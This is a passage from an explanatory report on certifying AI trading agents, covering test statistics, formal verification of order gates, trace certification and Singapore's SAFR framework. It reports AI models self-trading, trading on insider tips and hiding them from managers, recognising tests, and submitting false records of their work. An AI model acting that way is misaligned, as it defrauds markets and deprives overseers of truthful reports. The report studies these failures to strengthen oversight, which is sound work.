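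The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Only 16 of the 89 orders it rejected would have caused a self-trade, while 63 broke a limit on how many price levels the agent could quote at once. A narrower gate would probably have stopped the self-trades with a smaller reduction in two-sided trading.

### Why zero alerts can mean very little

The gate also reduced self-trades to zero, but this result was certain before the sessions began. The gate rejects any order that would trade with the agent's own orders, so the detector had no self-trades to find, however often Sonnet attempted them.

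The same thing can happen when the two controls use different limits. One of *TradeGauntlet*'s detectors raises an alert only if certain orders on one side of the book add up to at least three times the normal quantity at the best prices. The gate stops them at twice the normal quantity. Once admitted, an order can only shrink, as others trade with it or the agent cancels it, so the total never reaches three times the normal quantity. A broker that installed this gate would get a perfect score from the detector even if the detector were broken.

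Clause 12 of the specimen certificate already states that the gate rejects self-trades. If the broker added "no self-trade alerts in 250 simulated days", a supervisor might mistake it for separate evidence about the agent, but it would only repeat clause 12.

Attempted orders are more informative. The 16 rejected orders show that Sonnet kept trying to trade with itself after the gate was added. A certifier could first run the agent in simulation with the gate off, to see how it behaves, and then with the gate on, to see how much the gate reduces its performance. Any patterns the certifier plants to test the detector should bypass the gate. The certifier should also report how much the agent traded, since an agent that sends no orders never triggers an alert.

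Even when the gate is off, an agent may have a clean record only because the detector's rules are too narrow. An automated search in *TradeGauntlet* found trading patterns that exploited the simulated market's price response without triggering any of the conduct rules. The rules can also be too broad. One legitimate, scripted market maker triggered them in 34 of 40 sessions only because it renewed its quotes so often.

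### How many clean sessions are enough

If an agent misbehaves in a share p of sessions, and each session is independent of the others, the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of sessions therefore has about a 4% chance of completing a 30-session test without misbehaving.

Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate per session and n is the number of sessions, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 30 clean sessions show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean sessions, or about 120 years of trading if each session is a trading day.

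The 250 clean days in the specimen certificate give a limit of 1.2%. A year has about 250 trading days, so this result does not rule out an agent that spoofs on three days a year.

The same formula gives the false pass rate for agents that misbehave more or less often.

| How often the agent misbehaves | Passes 30 sessions | Passes 250 | Passes 3,000 | Passes 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 3 | under 0.01% | almost never | almost never | almost never |
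| 1 in 15 | 13% | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 8% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 78% | 5% | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 98% | 74% | 5% |

Sonnet with the reminder traded with itself in 2 of 30 sessions. If that is its true rate, it would pass a fresh 30-session test about one time in eight. A 250-session test would almost always catch the model, but would pass 78% of agents that misbehave once in 1,000 sessions. That pass rate is well above the 46% at which the certificate in the earlier example stopped being useful to the supervisor.

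These figures assume that the broker takes the test once. Since a language model's answers can vary, the broker could rerun a failed test with the same agent, which might then pass. An agent with a 13% chance of passing a 30-session test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of five. The certificate should therefore state how many attempts the broker made, including those it abandoned.

Running enough sessions can be cheap. All 1,680 of *TradeGauntlet*'s sessions cost $18.60 at list prices, or about one cent each, so 30,000 would cost around $330. Full trading days with a decision every minute would need about 30 times as many replies, which would cost about $11,000 at the same price per reply. Most of the sessions used Haiku, and another model might cost several times more. It is harder to make the sessions independent of each other and similar to live trading, both of which the 3/n rule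 assumes.

### Why live trading days don't fit the formula

Sonnet's 30 sessions in each row of the results came from only 15 price paths, because it traded on each path twice, once with prices that responded to its orders and once with prices that didn't. If the two sessions on a path always ended the same way, 30 clean sessions would provide only as much evidence as 15, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 9.5% to 18%. *TradeGauntlet*'s own confidence intervals account for this pairing.

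Live trading days are linked in more ways. If the broker's agent saves a false note about a company on Monday, the note can affect its quotes all week. A volatile day often follows another volatile day. A fault in the language model affects every day the agent uses that model. The problem gets worse if the certifier counts plans instead of days. In 250 days of 390 minutes, the agent makes 97,500 plans, and 3/n gives a limit of only 0.003%. But one misread headline at 9:30 could spoil every plan until the market closes.

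The test days may also differ from the live ones. Suppose one live day in 100 is unlike anything in the test, and the agent spoofs on half of those days. It could complete 30,000 test days without a fault and still spoof on one live day in 200, which is 50 times the rate that the test had supposedly ruled out. More test days of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

*TradeGauntlet* compared its simulated prices with those of five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. The real prices were two to four times as volatile from minute to minute, and had more extreme moves. A market maker that cancels old quotes in time when prices are calm might be too slow when they move faster.

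The researchers also had to assume how prices respond to the agent's orders. They checked this assumption in ABIDES, the simulator that Balch and colleagues used, where prices move only because other simulated traders react. Small orders moved prices about as much as the researchers had estimated from two of the Nasdaq stocks. Larger orders moved prices hardly any more than small ones, although the estimates implied a bigger effect. Either simulator could be wrong about large orders, which matter most in a crash.

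Evidence from outside finance is more encouraging. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed misbehavior. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate they measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2.

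Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The use of older conversations contributed much less. This is a bad sign for trading, where the environment includes other traders who react to the agent. With an error of a factor of five, the actual rate of manipulative sequences could be one in 2,000 when the forecast was one in 10,000. A supervisor would still learn far more from such a forecast than from a checkbox on a venue's website.

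The broker could run the new agent alongside its current system for a few months. The agent would see live prices and news, and the broker would record its orders without sending them. This test wouldn't show how the agent's trades affect prices, but the market conditions would be real, and the model couldn't have seen the outcomes in training.

### The insider-trading experiment

A certifier can also tempt an agent to break a rule. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, did this in 2023 in the insider trading research that Azzutti cites. It had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional company that was under pressure to perform. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model received an inside tip, traded on it and then left the tip out of its report to its manager. Nobody had told it to lie. The wording of its instructions strongly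 affected how likely it was to make the trade.

GPT-4 is now long out of date, but other models have done the same. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a transcript in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, trades on the tip in the same scenario. It leaves the tip out of its report to "maintain plausible deniability", and when the manager asks about the trade, it replies, "we were just lucky". A single transcript can't show how often this happens.

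Shkolnikov disputes what the original experiment proved. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the tempting opportunity, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader without any aim of its own to deceive. Chance also played a part, because GPT-4's output was partly random. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and hide the fact without any aim to deceive.

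He then ran new versions of the scenario on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Both leaned more towards hiding the tip when the manager didn't already know about it, which suggests that the chance to mislead her influenced them. The difference was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively. Giving the models a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than telling them to hide it. The experiments don't establish where the deceptive strategy came from when nobody had supplied it.

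A supervisor doesn't need to settle much of this dispute, because the coin-tossing machine would trade on inside information half the time and shouldn't be certified. The sensitivity to wording matters more. If changing a few words can move the result by 50 points, a pass applies only to the instructions and questions in the test. A certifier could plant inside tips in the agent's news feed, try several wordings, and compare the agent's reports with the record of what it had read.

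Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated cybersecurity exercises at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In one experiment, six of the seven models often went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said the attack would harm real people. Trading may be different, but an agent could answer every question about spoofing correctly and still spoof.

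### When the model recognises the test

In the same investigation, published in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models attacked less but recognised more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks might not reflect better alignment.

Models' awareness of being tested doesn't always distort the results much. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could tell tests from real use better than chance, but even the best did so only moderately well. Models that recognise a test may also behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may even behave worse when it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences,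 so a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use.

In certification, a failed test should count for more than a passed one. If the broker's agent spoofs in a simulation, the broker shouldn't be able to dismiss the result because the agent wrote that the market looked fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. A passed test is more ambiguous, so the certifier should state in the certificate what it did to keep the agent from noticing the test.

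One precaution is to remove obvious signs of a test. In *TradeGauntlet*, the background orders come in exactly ten lots at each of three price levels, which a model might well detect. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, their models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use. Running the broker's agent on live data would have a similar advantage if its instructions and account details didn't mention a trial.

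The certifier can also check its test result after launch. If the gate rejected 1 order in 1,000 during the test but rejects 1 in 100 in live trading, either the market or the agent differed from the test. Even without knowing which, the supervisor could see that the test had predicted live trading poorly.

### What an imperfect test still catches

Even an imperfect test can still keep the worst agents from being certified. Sonnet's self-trading was so common that ten test sessions, at a total cost of perhaps a dollar, would have had a 98% chance of revealing it. No broker should launch an agent with a fault like that, and a supervisor could reasonably refuse an agent whose owner hadn't checked for it.

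In 2005, when Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg, a test with a single customer order could have shown that the function no longer stopped. But a test of the new code in July 2012 might well have passed, since the code worked on the seven servers that had it. Only a test of all eight servers as installed would have found the problem. A certifier should therefore test the system that will trade, rather than a clean copy in a laboratory.

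The reply works for frequent faults, and the certificate should be limited to those. An accurate version of clause 13 might read: "Reviewers found no spoofing in 250 simulated days. If the days were independent, we can be 95% confident that the agent would spoof on no more than 1.2% of days like these. The agent may have recognised the simulation." This version is less reassuring than the original, but the supervisor can use it to work out which agents the test would have caught.

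Testing helps much less with rare disasters. An agent that sends runaway orders one day in 1,000 would pass the 250-day test 78% of the time, and that one day could bankrupt the broker. A gate that limits what the agent can do on its worst day, however it behaves, would be more effective.

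## What can be proved about controls and single actions

A test covers only the trading days it includes. For some parts of a trading system, engineers can do better with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. They write the property in a precise language, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Creating Safe and Fair Markets*, explain the idea with a program that sorts lists of numbers. A tester could try a million lists and still miss the one that makes the program fail, but a proof by induction can cover every list. The proof first shows that the program sorts the shortest list correctly, then that if the program sorts a list correctly, it still does so after someone adds another number.

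### A proof that a position limit holds

Clause 9 of the specimen certificate states that the gate rejects any order that could take the position in one share above 1,000, counting open orders. Let h be the number of shares the broker holds and b the number in its open buy orders. The property to prove is that, at every moment,

h + b ≤ 1,000

This is true in the morning, when both numbers are zero. After that, only four events can change them:

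- The agent sends an order to buy q shares. The gate accepts it only if h + b + q ≤ 1,000.
- Someone sells x shares to one of the broker's buy orders. Then h rises by x and b falls by x, so the sum stays the same.
- The venue confirms that it has cancelled a buy order, and b falls.
- The broker sells shares, and h falls.

If the sum is 1,000 or less, none of these events can raise it above 1,000, so no sequence of them, of any length, can either. The limit therefore holds even on days unlike any in the simulations.

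Suppose a small programming mistake makes the gate subtract an order from b as soon as the agent asks to cancel it. The broker holds 900 shares and has an open order for 100 more. The agent asks to cancel that order and sends another for 100, which the gate accepts. But the old order trades before the cancellation reaches the venue, the new order trades too, and the broker ends up with 1,100 shares. Hundreds of simulated days might never include this timing, but the proof would fail because a trade can now raise h without lowering b. Verification software can often report such a failure as a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the property.

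### A ranking with no first place

The best-known work of this kind on trading systems is about venues. In January 2015 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million over its American dark pool, a private venue that doesn't display its orders. According to the SEC (2015), UBS failed to tell all its subscribers about an order type that it pitched almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders.

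Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, then examined the description of the dark pool that UBS filed with the SEC that June. They translated its rules into about 800 lines of code for Imandra, the verification software their company sells. One property they checked was that the venue ranks orders consistently. If a ≻ b means that order a ranks ahead of order b, then for all orders a, b and c on the same side of the market,

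if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c

Imandra found a counterexample. The one below has the same structure but simpler numbers. All three orders are at the same price. A "conditional" order is an expression of interest whose owner gets an invitation to trade.

| Order | Type | Arrived | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 10:01 | 500 |
| B | Conditional | 10:01 | 400 |
| C | Conditional | 10:00 | 300 |

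A ranks ahead of B because they arrived together and firm orders take priority. B ranks ahead of C because the larger of two conditional orders goes first. But C ranks ahead of A because C arrived earlier. So each order is behind another one, and the venue has no consistent way to decide which order trades first.

In the version Imandra published online, the software finds its counterexample in 0.042 seconds. The counterexample includes a negative price, which no real share has, but the conflict doesn't depend on that.

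Anyone can check the counterexample by hand, so it matters little that Ignatovich and Passmore had a product to sell and wrote the study for a UBS competition, which they won. It matters more that they worked from an ambiguous English document without consulting UBS. They showed that the ranking, as they understood it from the document, didn't work, but the live system may have resolved the conflict sensibly.

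### From the design to the running system

Academic researchers have since proved that much of the core logic of exchanges is correct. *Double Auctions* (2024) verifies programs that match many buyers with many sellers. The verification uses about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of code. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) covers continuous trading, the kind in an ordinary order book, and proves that the rules fully determine how much each buy order trades with each sell order.

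Because a day's orders have only one correct outcome, a supervisor can run them through a verified program and compare the results with the trades that the exchange reported. Any difference is an error, and the supervisor doesn't need to see the exchange's code. *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) provides checkers fast enough to monitor existing exchanges. A certifier could check a broker's gate the same way, by running the day's orders through a verified copy of the gate and looking for decisions that differ.

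A proof applies to a particular program, which may not be the one that is running. A proof about Knight's new router code could have been correct and still not have covered the eighth server, which was running the old code. For this reason, Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, recommends that a firm write a precise model of its system, prove the required properties, use the model to generate tests for the actual software, and then keep comparing live behaviour with the model.

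The generated tests can be far more thorough than handwritten ones. Ignatovich and Passmore analysed a simple exchange and found that checking one fairness rule meant examining over 400,000 distinct kinds of situation.

### Why nobody can yet prove the same about the language model

A gate has a handful of rules, so a proof can cover every case. A neural network has many simple units, and in a common design the input turns each one on or off. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software can rule out most combinations without examining each one, and researchers have proved useful properties of small networks. One is that a tiny change in the input can't flip the output, which would address Hall's worry about a signal jumping from "buy" to "strong sell". *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) cites a verified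 program for checking proofs about neural networks. Large language models are harder to verify, partly because they have billions of parameters.

The other part is that nobody knows how to write a property like "the agent's quotes are sensible in light of the news" as a formula, as we can with "the position never exceeds 1,000 shares." A faster computer wouldn't solve this problem.

The proof about the gate avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the language model. It covers every possible order, including orders from a model that is trying to break the limit, so it stays valid when the AI company updates the model.

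Because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, it doesn't show whether the agent trades well or honestly. If all 40 of the broker's stocks trade at $100, the limit of 1,000 shares of each keeps the agent's holdings to $4 million. The agent could still buy the full $4 million just before a 10% fall and lose $400,000, with every order passing the gate.

### Translating rules into code

Someone has to turn the firm's rules into formulas before a computer can check them. *Type-Checked Compliance* proposes having an AI do this. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translates it into Lean, a programming language for proofs. Each order the agent proposes then becomes a mathematical claim that the order satisfies all the rules. If Lean can verify the claim, the order goes out. Otherwise the system blocks it and records why.

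The weak point is the translation, as *Type-Checked Compliance* acknowledges. One of its own sample rules forbids trades "exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". For a firm with $10 million, this could mean at least three things:

- Each trade is at most 10% of the morning's capital. The agent can spend all $10 million in ten trades.
- Each trade is at most 10% of whatever capital is left. After ten trades of the maximum size, about $3.5 million remains.
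- All the day's trades together are at most 10% of the capital. The agent must stop after spending $1 million.

Lean would accept any of these because each is a consistent rule, and it can't detect that a rule has been misunderstood. An officer who can't read Lean could still mark which of 20 sample orders the rule should block, which would quickly reveal a wrong translation.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so formal verification should get cheaper. Kerber writes in *Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software* that its cost was already falling and that financial firms including Bridgewater and Goldman Sachs were applying it. But proving that a system follows the wrong rule is no help, so more of the effort will have to go into deciding what the rules should be.

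### No certificate, no execution

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu, Wang and Capponi, 2026) extends this idea from single orders to everything an agent does during a task. It centers on the trace, a sequential record of the steps, evidence and orders in one piece of an agent's work. Before anything is executed, the trace is a proposal, which might list the news the agent read, the approvals it has and the orders it proposes to send.

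The design has three parts. A generator, such as the broker's language model with its quoting program, proposes a trace. A separate checker compares the trace with a written policy and either issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or escalates it to a person or a stronger checker. An executor carries out only certified traces. The generator can supply evidence, but its statement that the trace is allowed doesn't count as a certificate.

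Let τ be a trace, P the set of traces that the policy permits, and C the set that the checker certifies. Simplified slightly, the four axioms are:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy boundary | P is a subset of all possible traces | The policy settles, for every trace, whether it is allowed |
| Sound certification | C ⊆ P | The checker never certifies a forbidden trace |
| Execution authorization | Execute(τ) ⟹ τ ∈ C | The executor carries out only certified traces |
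| Execution conformance | If τ ∈ P and the actual trace τ′ conforms to τ, then τ′ ∈ P | Following an allowed plan keeps the agent within the policy |

The last axiom also requires that, if events depart from the plan, the executor halt, undo its work or escalate before it does anything irreversible.

The main theorem is

Execute(τ) ⟹ τ ∈ P

or in words, the executor only carries out traces that the policy permits. The proof takes two lines. If the executor carries out τ, then τ is in C, by execution authorization. Everything in C is also in P, by sound certification, so τ is in P. A further theorem uses the conformance axiom to show that what the agent actually did was permitted too.

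### Three orders of 40 lots

Checking whole traces matters because several allowed actions can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose an agent trading futures may not place an order above 50 lots or let its total exposure exceed 100 lots. It starts with no position and proposes three purchases of 40 lots each. Each order is within the 50-lot limit, but together they would raise its exposure to 120 lots.

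| Order | Size | Within the 50-lot order limit? | Exposure afterwards | Within the 100-lot exposure limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Yes | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | Yes | 80 | Yes |
| 3 | 40 | Yes | 120 | No |

A checker that examines each order by itself can approve orders that together break a limit. Liu and colleagues prove this with an example in which three purchases of 10% each are approved but together exceed a 20% limit on exposure to one industry.

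A checker that is given the whole trace rejects it before the first order goes out. If the agent proposes the orders one at a time, the checker certifies the first two and rejects the last, provided it has kept a record of the exposure from the first two. Liu and colleagues call this record "proof memory", and their principle is that a checker can certify only what its memory lets it distinguish.

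Using history to enforce simple limits isn't new. The gate in the specimen certificate already tracks the position, and ESMA expects firms to check an original order as well as its slices. Traces add more when a rule depends on other kinds of history, such as whether a manager approved this exact trade within the past hour or whether the agent used a forbidden source of information.

The memory also has to cover everything that affects the limit. If the agent trades on two venues and each has its own checker, it could buy 80 lots on each and reach 160. Timing can cause the same problem on one venue. When exposure is 80 lots, two orders for 20 might reach the checker at the same moment. Each alone would bring the total to 100, so a checker that compares both with the current 80 would approve both, and the total would become 120. The checker therefore has to reserve exposure for one order before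 it checks the next.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context Is Not Authority* that a system may reserve margin for an order and later treat the reservation as permission to send it, without checking the latest price or risk limits. Their design gives each kind of approval its own type of receipt, so that one can't substitute for another, and checks permission again if the market or account has changed. A prototype gave the same answers as the reference version in all 616 of their test cases. They acknowledge that this shows the prototype follows the design, but not how often the design's decisions are safe. A cryptocurrency platform has used part of the system in production to control replies to customers, not trades.

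### What the axioms take for granted

The theorem follows from the axioms, so any doubt about the design must be about whether the axioms hold in practice. Liu and colleagues report no experiments and describe their work as a framework, not a finished system.

Sound certification is the most demanding axiom. Engineers can prove it for a position limit such as h + b ≤ 1,000. The proof is much harder if the checker must judge whether a news report supports a trade. If a language model makes that judgment, nobody can currently prove that it is always right.

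Soundness alone is also easy to achieve in a useless way, since a checker that rejects everything never certifies a forbidden trace. Liu and colleagues therefore measure both kinds of error. Let g be the share of proposed traces that the policy forbids, m the share that are allowed but don't get a certificate, and u the share that are forbidden but get one anyway. The share that the checker certifies is then

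1 − g − m + u

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 traces, of which 950 are allowed and 50 are forbidden. The checker wrongly refuses 76 of the allowed traces and wrongly certifies 2 of the forbidden ones. It therefore certifies 950 − 76 + 2 = 876 traces (87.6%), and about 0.23% of these are forbidden. A supervisor would want to know both error rates, because frequent wrong refusals give staff a reason to bypass the checker.

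Conformance is also difficult in a market. An agent might plan to buy 40 lots and sell them a minute later, but then find no buyer. It can't undo the purchase, because the seller has been paid. The checker would have to certify the plan for every way the orders might trade, including the case where only the purchase goes through. The gate does this for position limits by counting open orders as if they had already traded.

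The most serious problem is that "permitted" in the theorem means only that the written policy allows the trace. If the policy contains only size and position limits of 10,000 shares, it permits the 5,000-share order in the spoofing example. The checker would be right to certify that order, and the theorem would still be true. Adding the rule that caps buy orders at five times the sell orders would block it. But with 200 shares on offer, a decoy order for 900 would still pass, and it might mislead buyers almost as well. Liu and colleagues accept that the checker can certify harmful behaviour if the policy is incomplete.

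Regulators' guidelines don't usually provide a complete specification either, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent, according to *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019). It is easy to write contradictory rules by accident. For example, a market maker might have one rule to keep buy and sell orders on display at all times, and another never to hold or bid for more than 1,000 shares. Once it holds 1,000, it can't obey both. Verification software is good at finding such conflicts, which is useful even if nobody certifies an agent.

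It helps much less with rules that depend on intent, for the same reasons that spoofing is hard to certify. It also helps much less with rules that depend on an order's effect on the market. Whether a sale contributes to disorderly trading, for example, depends partly on what other firms do in the next few seconds. A checker that has to decide before the sale can only forecast that effect, and a forecast can't be sound in the sense the theorem requires.

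### The time a check takes

A check also has to finish before the market moves. *Type-Checked Compliance* puts the time for a Lean check at about 5 microseconds, but this number comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for computer access permissions. Arithmetic on an order's size should be similarly fast. Checking where a piece of news came from or repeating a calculation would presumably take much longer.

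The broker's agent may have 160 orders open, one to buy and one to sell each of 40 stocks on each of two venues. If the whole market falls, it needs to replace all of them. The gate can check the 160 replacements one after another in less than a thousandth of a second at 5 microseconds per check, but needs eight seconds at 50 milliseconds per check. If other traders sell to 40 of the outdated buy orders during those eight seconds, and each order loses $320 as in the first market-making example, the delay costs the broker $12,800.

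The broker can avoid most of this delay by having the slow checker examine the language model's plan and the news behind it once a minute, while the gate applies only arithmetic to each order. Cancellations should go through without any check, because a delayed cancellation leaves the broker exposed. The gate therefore can't stop a spoofer from cancelling a decoy order, so it has to block the decoy before it goes out.

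Escalating to a person takes longer still. A trader might have time to review a change in the agent's position limit, but not an individual quote. Liu and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the certificate to the risk, from simple logging for harmless steps to outside or regulator-grade review for actions that could affect the whole financial system.

### Singapore's framework for checks at the moment of action

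On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper with a similar design. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) names HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa among the banks and technology companies that helped write it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what supervisors expect or hint at future rules.

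The framework puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four components: the first confirms which registered agent is acting, a repository holds the firm's rules, a "disposition engine" applies them to the proposed action, and a log that is hard to alter records the decision. The agent must submit a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence, similar to what Liu and colleagues call a proposed trace.

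The engine can deny an action, escalate it, execute it automatically, or "observe" it by letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. In Liu and colleagues' design, an action without a certificate can't proceed. SAFR also allows checks that are only probably right, such as checks on the quality of the agent's evidence. So there is no theorem that every executed action obeys the policy, but firms can use SAFR for rules that nobody knows how to write as formulas.

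According to the white paper Boksic quotes, escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline. Nobody at Knight acted on its e-mail warnings. A checkpoint that holds an action until someone responds would be an improvement, at least for actions that can wait.

SAFR also recognises that an attacker could make an agent submit a false but consistent record of its work. Boksic has an interest in stressing this risk, because his company sells software that records what agents actually send, but the point is sound. Fintech News Singapore explains that a firm can either have the agent produce the record or place a gateway that intercepts the agent's messages. The gateway would suit the broker better because it records the actual order, whatever the agent reports, but it wouldn't show what the agent read or why it placed the order.

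SAFR covers agents that submit trading orders, but the reported trials involve payments, wealth management and client communication. It is unclear how well the framework would work for a market maker that replaces 160 orders within a second.

A checkpoint like this and a certificate can support each other. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that checks at the moment of action enforce limits that outsiders can't inspect, but that publishing a description of an agent's limits doesn't enforce them. In the broker's case, the supervisor would learn from the certificate that the limit is 1,000 shares, and the gate would enforce it.

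### Showing compliance without revealing the strategy

A zero-knowledge proof might ease the conflict between inspecting an agent's records and keeping the broker's strategy secret, because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zk-Agreements* (2025) gives the general form, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret value w that satisfies a condition C(x, w), where x is public. The chance of a convincing proof for a false statement is negligible.

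For the broker, x could be the 1,000-share limit and a digital fingerprint of the day's trading log, and w could be the log itself. The broker would prove that it has a log with this fingerprint in which the position never exceeded 1,000 shares. The supervisor would learn that the broker kept to the limit, but not what the agent read, planned or bought.

Researchers have applied the technique to several parts of finance. *Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading* (2021) shows how to prove that a trading decision came from a known type of strategy with secret settings. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit of a bank's credit model in which the auditor learns only whether the declared model produced the scores from approved data. *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (2025) suggests that developers could prove an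 agent's backtest results to an investment fund without handing over the agent. The fund should still ask how many backtests the developer ran before choosing one to prove.

Simpler methods also exist for secrets that only have to last a short time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of private trading systems, describes an auction called BlockAuction in which traders first publish only fingerprints of their encrypted orders. After the auction, the operator publishes the matches and the keys to the matched orders, so traders can check the result and challenge it. Unmatched orders stay hidden from everyone except their owners and the operator.

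A proof of this kind can be valid even when its inputs are false. *Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading* notes that a trader could feed false prices into the calculation, and its solution is to make the prices public inputs that the other side can compare with its own. The broker could likewise leave some orders out of its log, so the supervisor could require a proof that the log matches the venues' own records of every order they received.

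Those same records reduce the need for secrecy, because a supervisor that already gets the broker's orders and trades from the venues can add up the position itself. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for checking claims that can't be settled from order records, such as whether the certified version of the quoting program produced the orders. They would also be useful when the broker doesn't trust a venue or private certifier with its strategy. But a supervisor investigating possible spoofing would need to read the agent's notes and plans, which such a proof conceals.

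## What happens to a certificate when the agent changes

The specimen certificate for the broker's agent is valid until 28 February 2027, or until a change that may alter the agent's behaviour. For an agent that takes notes on each day's trading, such a change could come on the first night. The main objection to certifying trading agents starts from this problem:

1. A certificate describes the system that the certifier tested.
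2. The system that trades keeps changing after the test.
3. Therefore the certificate soon describes a system that no longer exists.

On the rules for financial models, *The Agentic Regulator* similarly argues that even periodic reviews are not enough for agentic systems and that these systems need real-time oversight.

The conclusion matters to a supervisor only if the changes undermine the certificate's claims, and some claims hold after almost any change. The gate will still reject orders above 200 shares after the AI company replaces its language model, because the proof about the gate doesn't depend on the model. The claim that reviewers found no spoofing in 250 simulated days remains true as a record of the test, but the supervisor wants to use it as a forecast, and how fast the forecast loses its value depends on what has changed.

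### Six kinds of change

| Change | Does the agent change? | Who knows when? | What the old test results describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, when the firm installs the new model | The firm | The previous version |
| Learning while trading | Yes, continuously | Nobody can name a date | The starting point |
| New instructions or memories | Yes, when staff edit the instructions or the agent takes notes | The firm, if it keeps logs | The agent without the new text |
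| Supplier's silent model update | Yes | Only the supplier | The previous model |
| New tools or data | Yes, usually when the firm chooses | The firm, or the company that supplies the data | The agent with its old inputs |
| Changed market | No | Anyone watching the market, though perhaps late | The same agent in a different market |

Retraining is the easiest of these changes for a certifier to handle, because the firm controls when the agent changes. A firm that replaces its price-forecasting model once a month can keep using the certified version until the new one has passed its tests, so the certificate never has to describe the wrong version.

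The objection is strongest against an agent that learns while it trades. By the end of the first day, the tested version no longer exists, and no later version lasts long enough for anyone to test it properly. A certifier could still certify limits on what the agent can learn to do, such as a spread that always stays between ten cents and a dollar. But an agent can learn manipulative behavior by trial and error, so a clean record before launch is weak evidence of how it will behave six months later.

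Researchers are looking for guarantees that would still hold after this kind of change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for an AI analyst that judges one study after another while its method keeps changing. The theory is meant to limit how often the analyst wrongly takes a consequential step, such as declaring two drugs equivalent, and the analyst can hand a study to a human expert. Each study tests a definite hypothesis, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a trading agent's quote that stays in the market for a minute.

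Staff can date and save each edit to the agent's instructions, as they would a change to code, but even a short edit can have a large effect. In *TradeGauntlet*, adding one sentence made Sonnet's self-trades much rarer. The agent's memory changes without anyone editing it, so unless the broker clears or restricts that memory, the agent that trades will differ from the one that was tested.

A silent update by the AI company is harder to handle because the broker doesn't know it has happened. The broker could check for one by giving the model the same 200 saved situations every morning before the market opens and comparing its plans with those from the day of certification. At *TradeGauntlet*'s average price per reply, this would cost less than 20 cents a day. If an update changed the model's plans in 2% of situations, the check would include at least one changed plan about 98% of the time.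 But a language model can also answer differently from one morning to the next without an update. The broker would first have to measure this normal variation, and a small update might be hard to distinguish from it.

New tools and data can change an agent's trades even if its model and instructions stay the same. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied favoured the three rising coins listed on their screen. If a programmer had lengthened the list to ten, the agents would probably have bought different coins.

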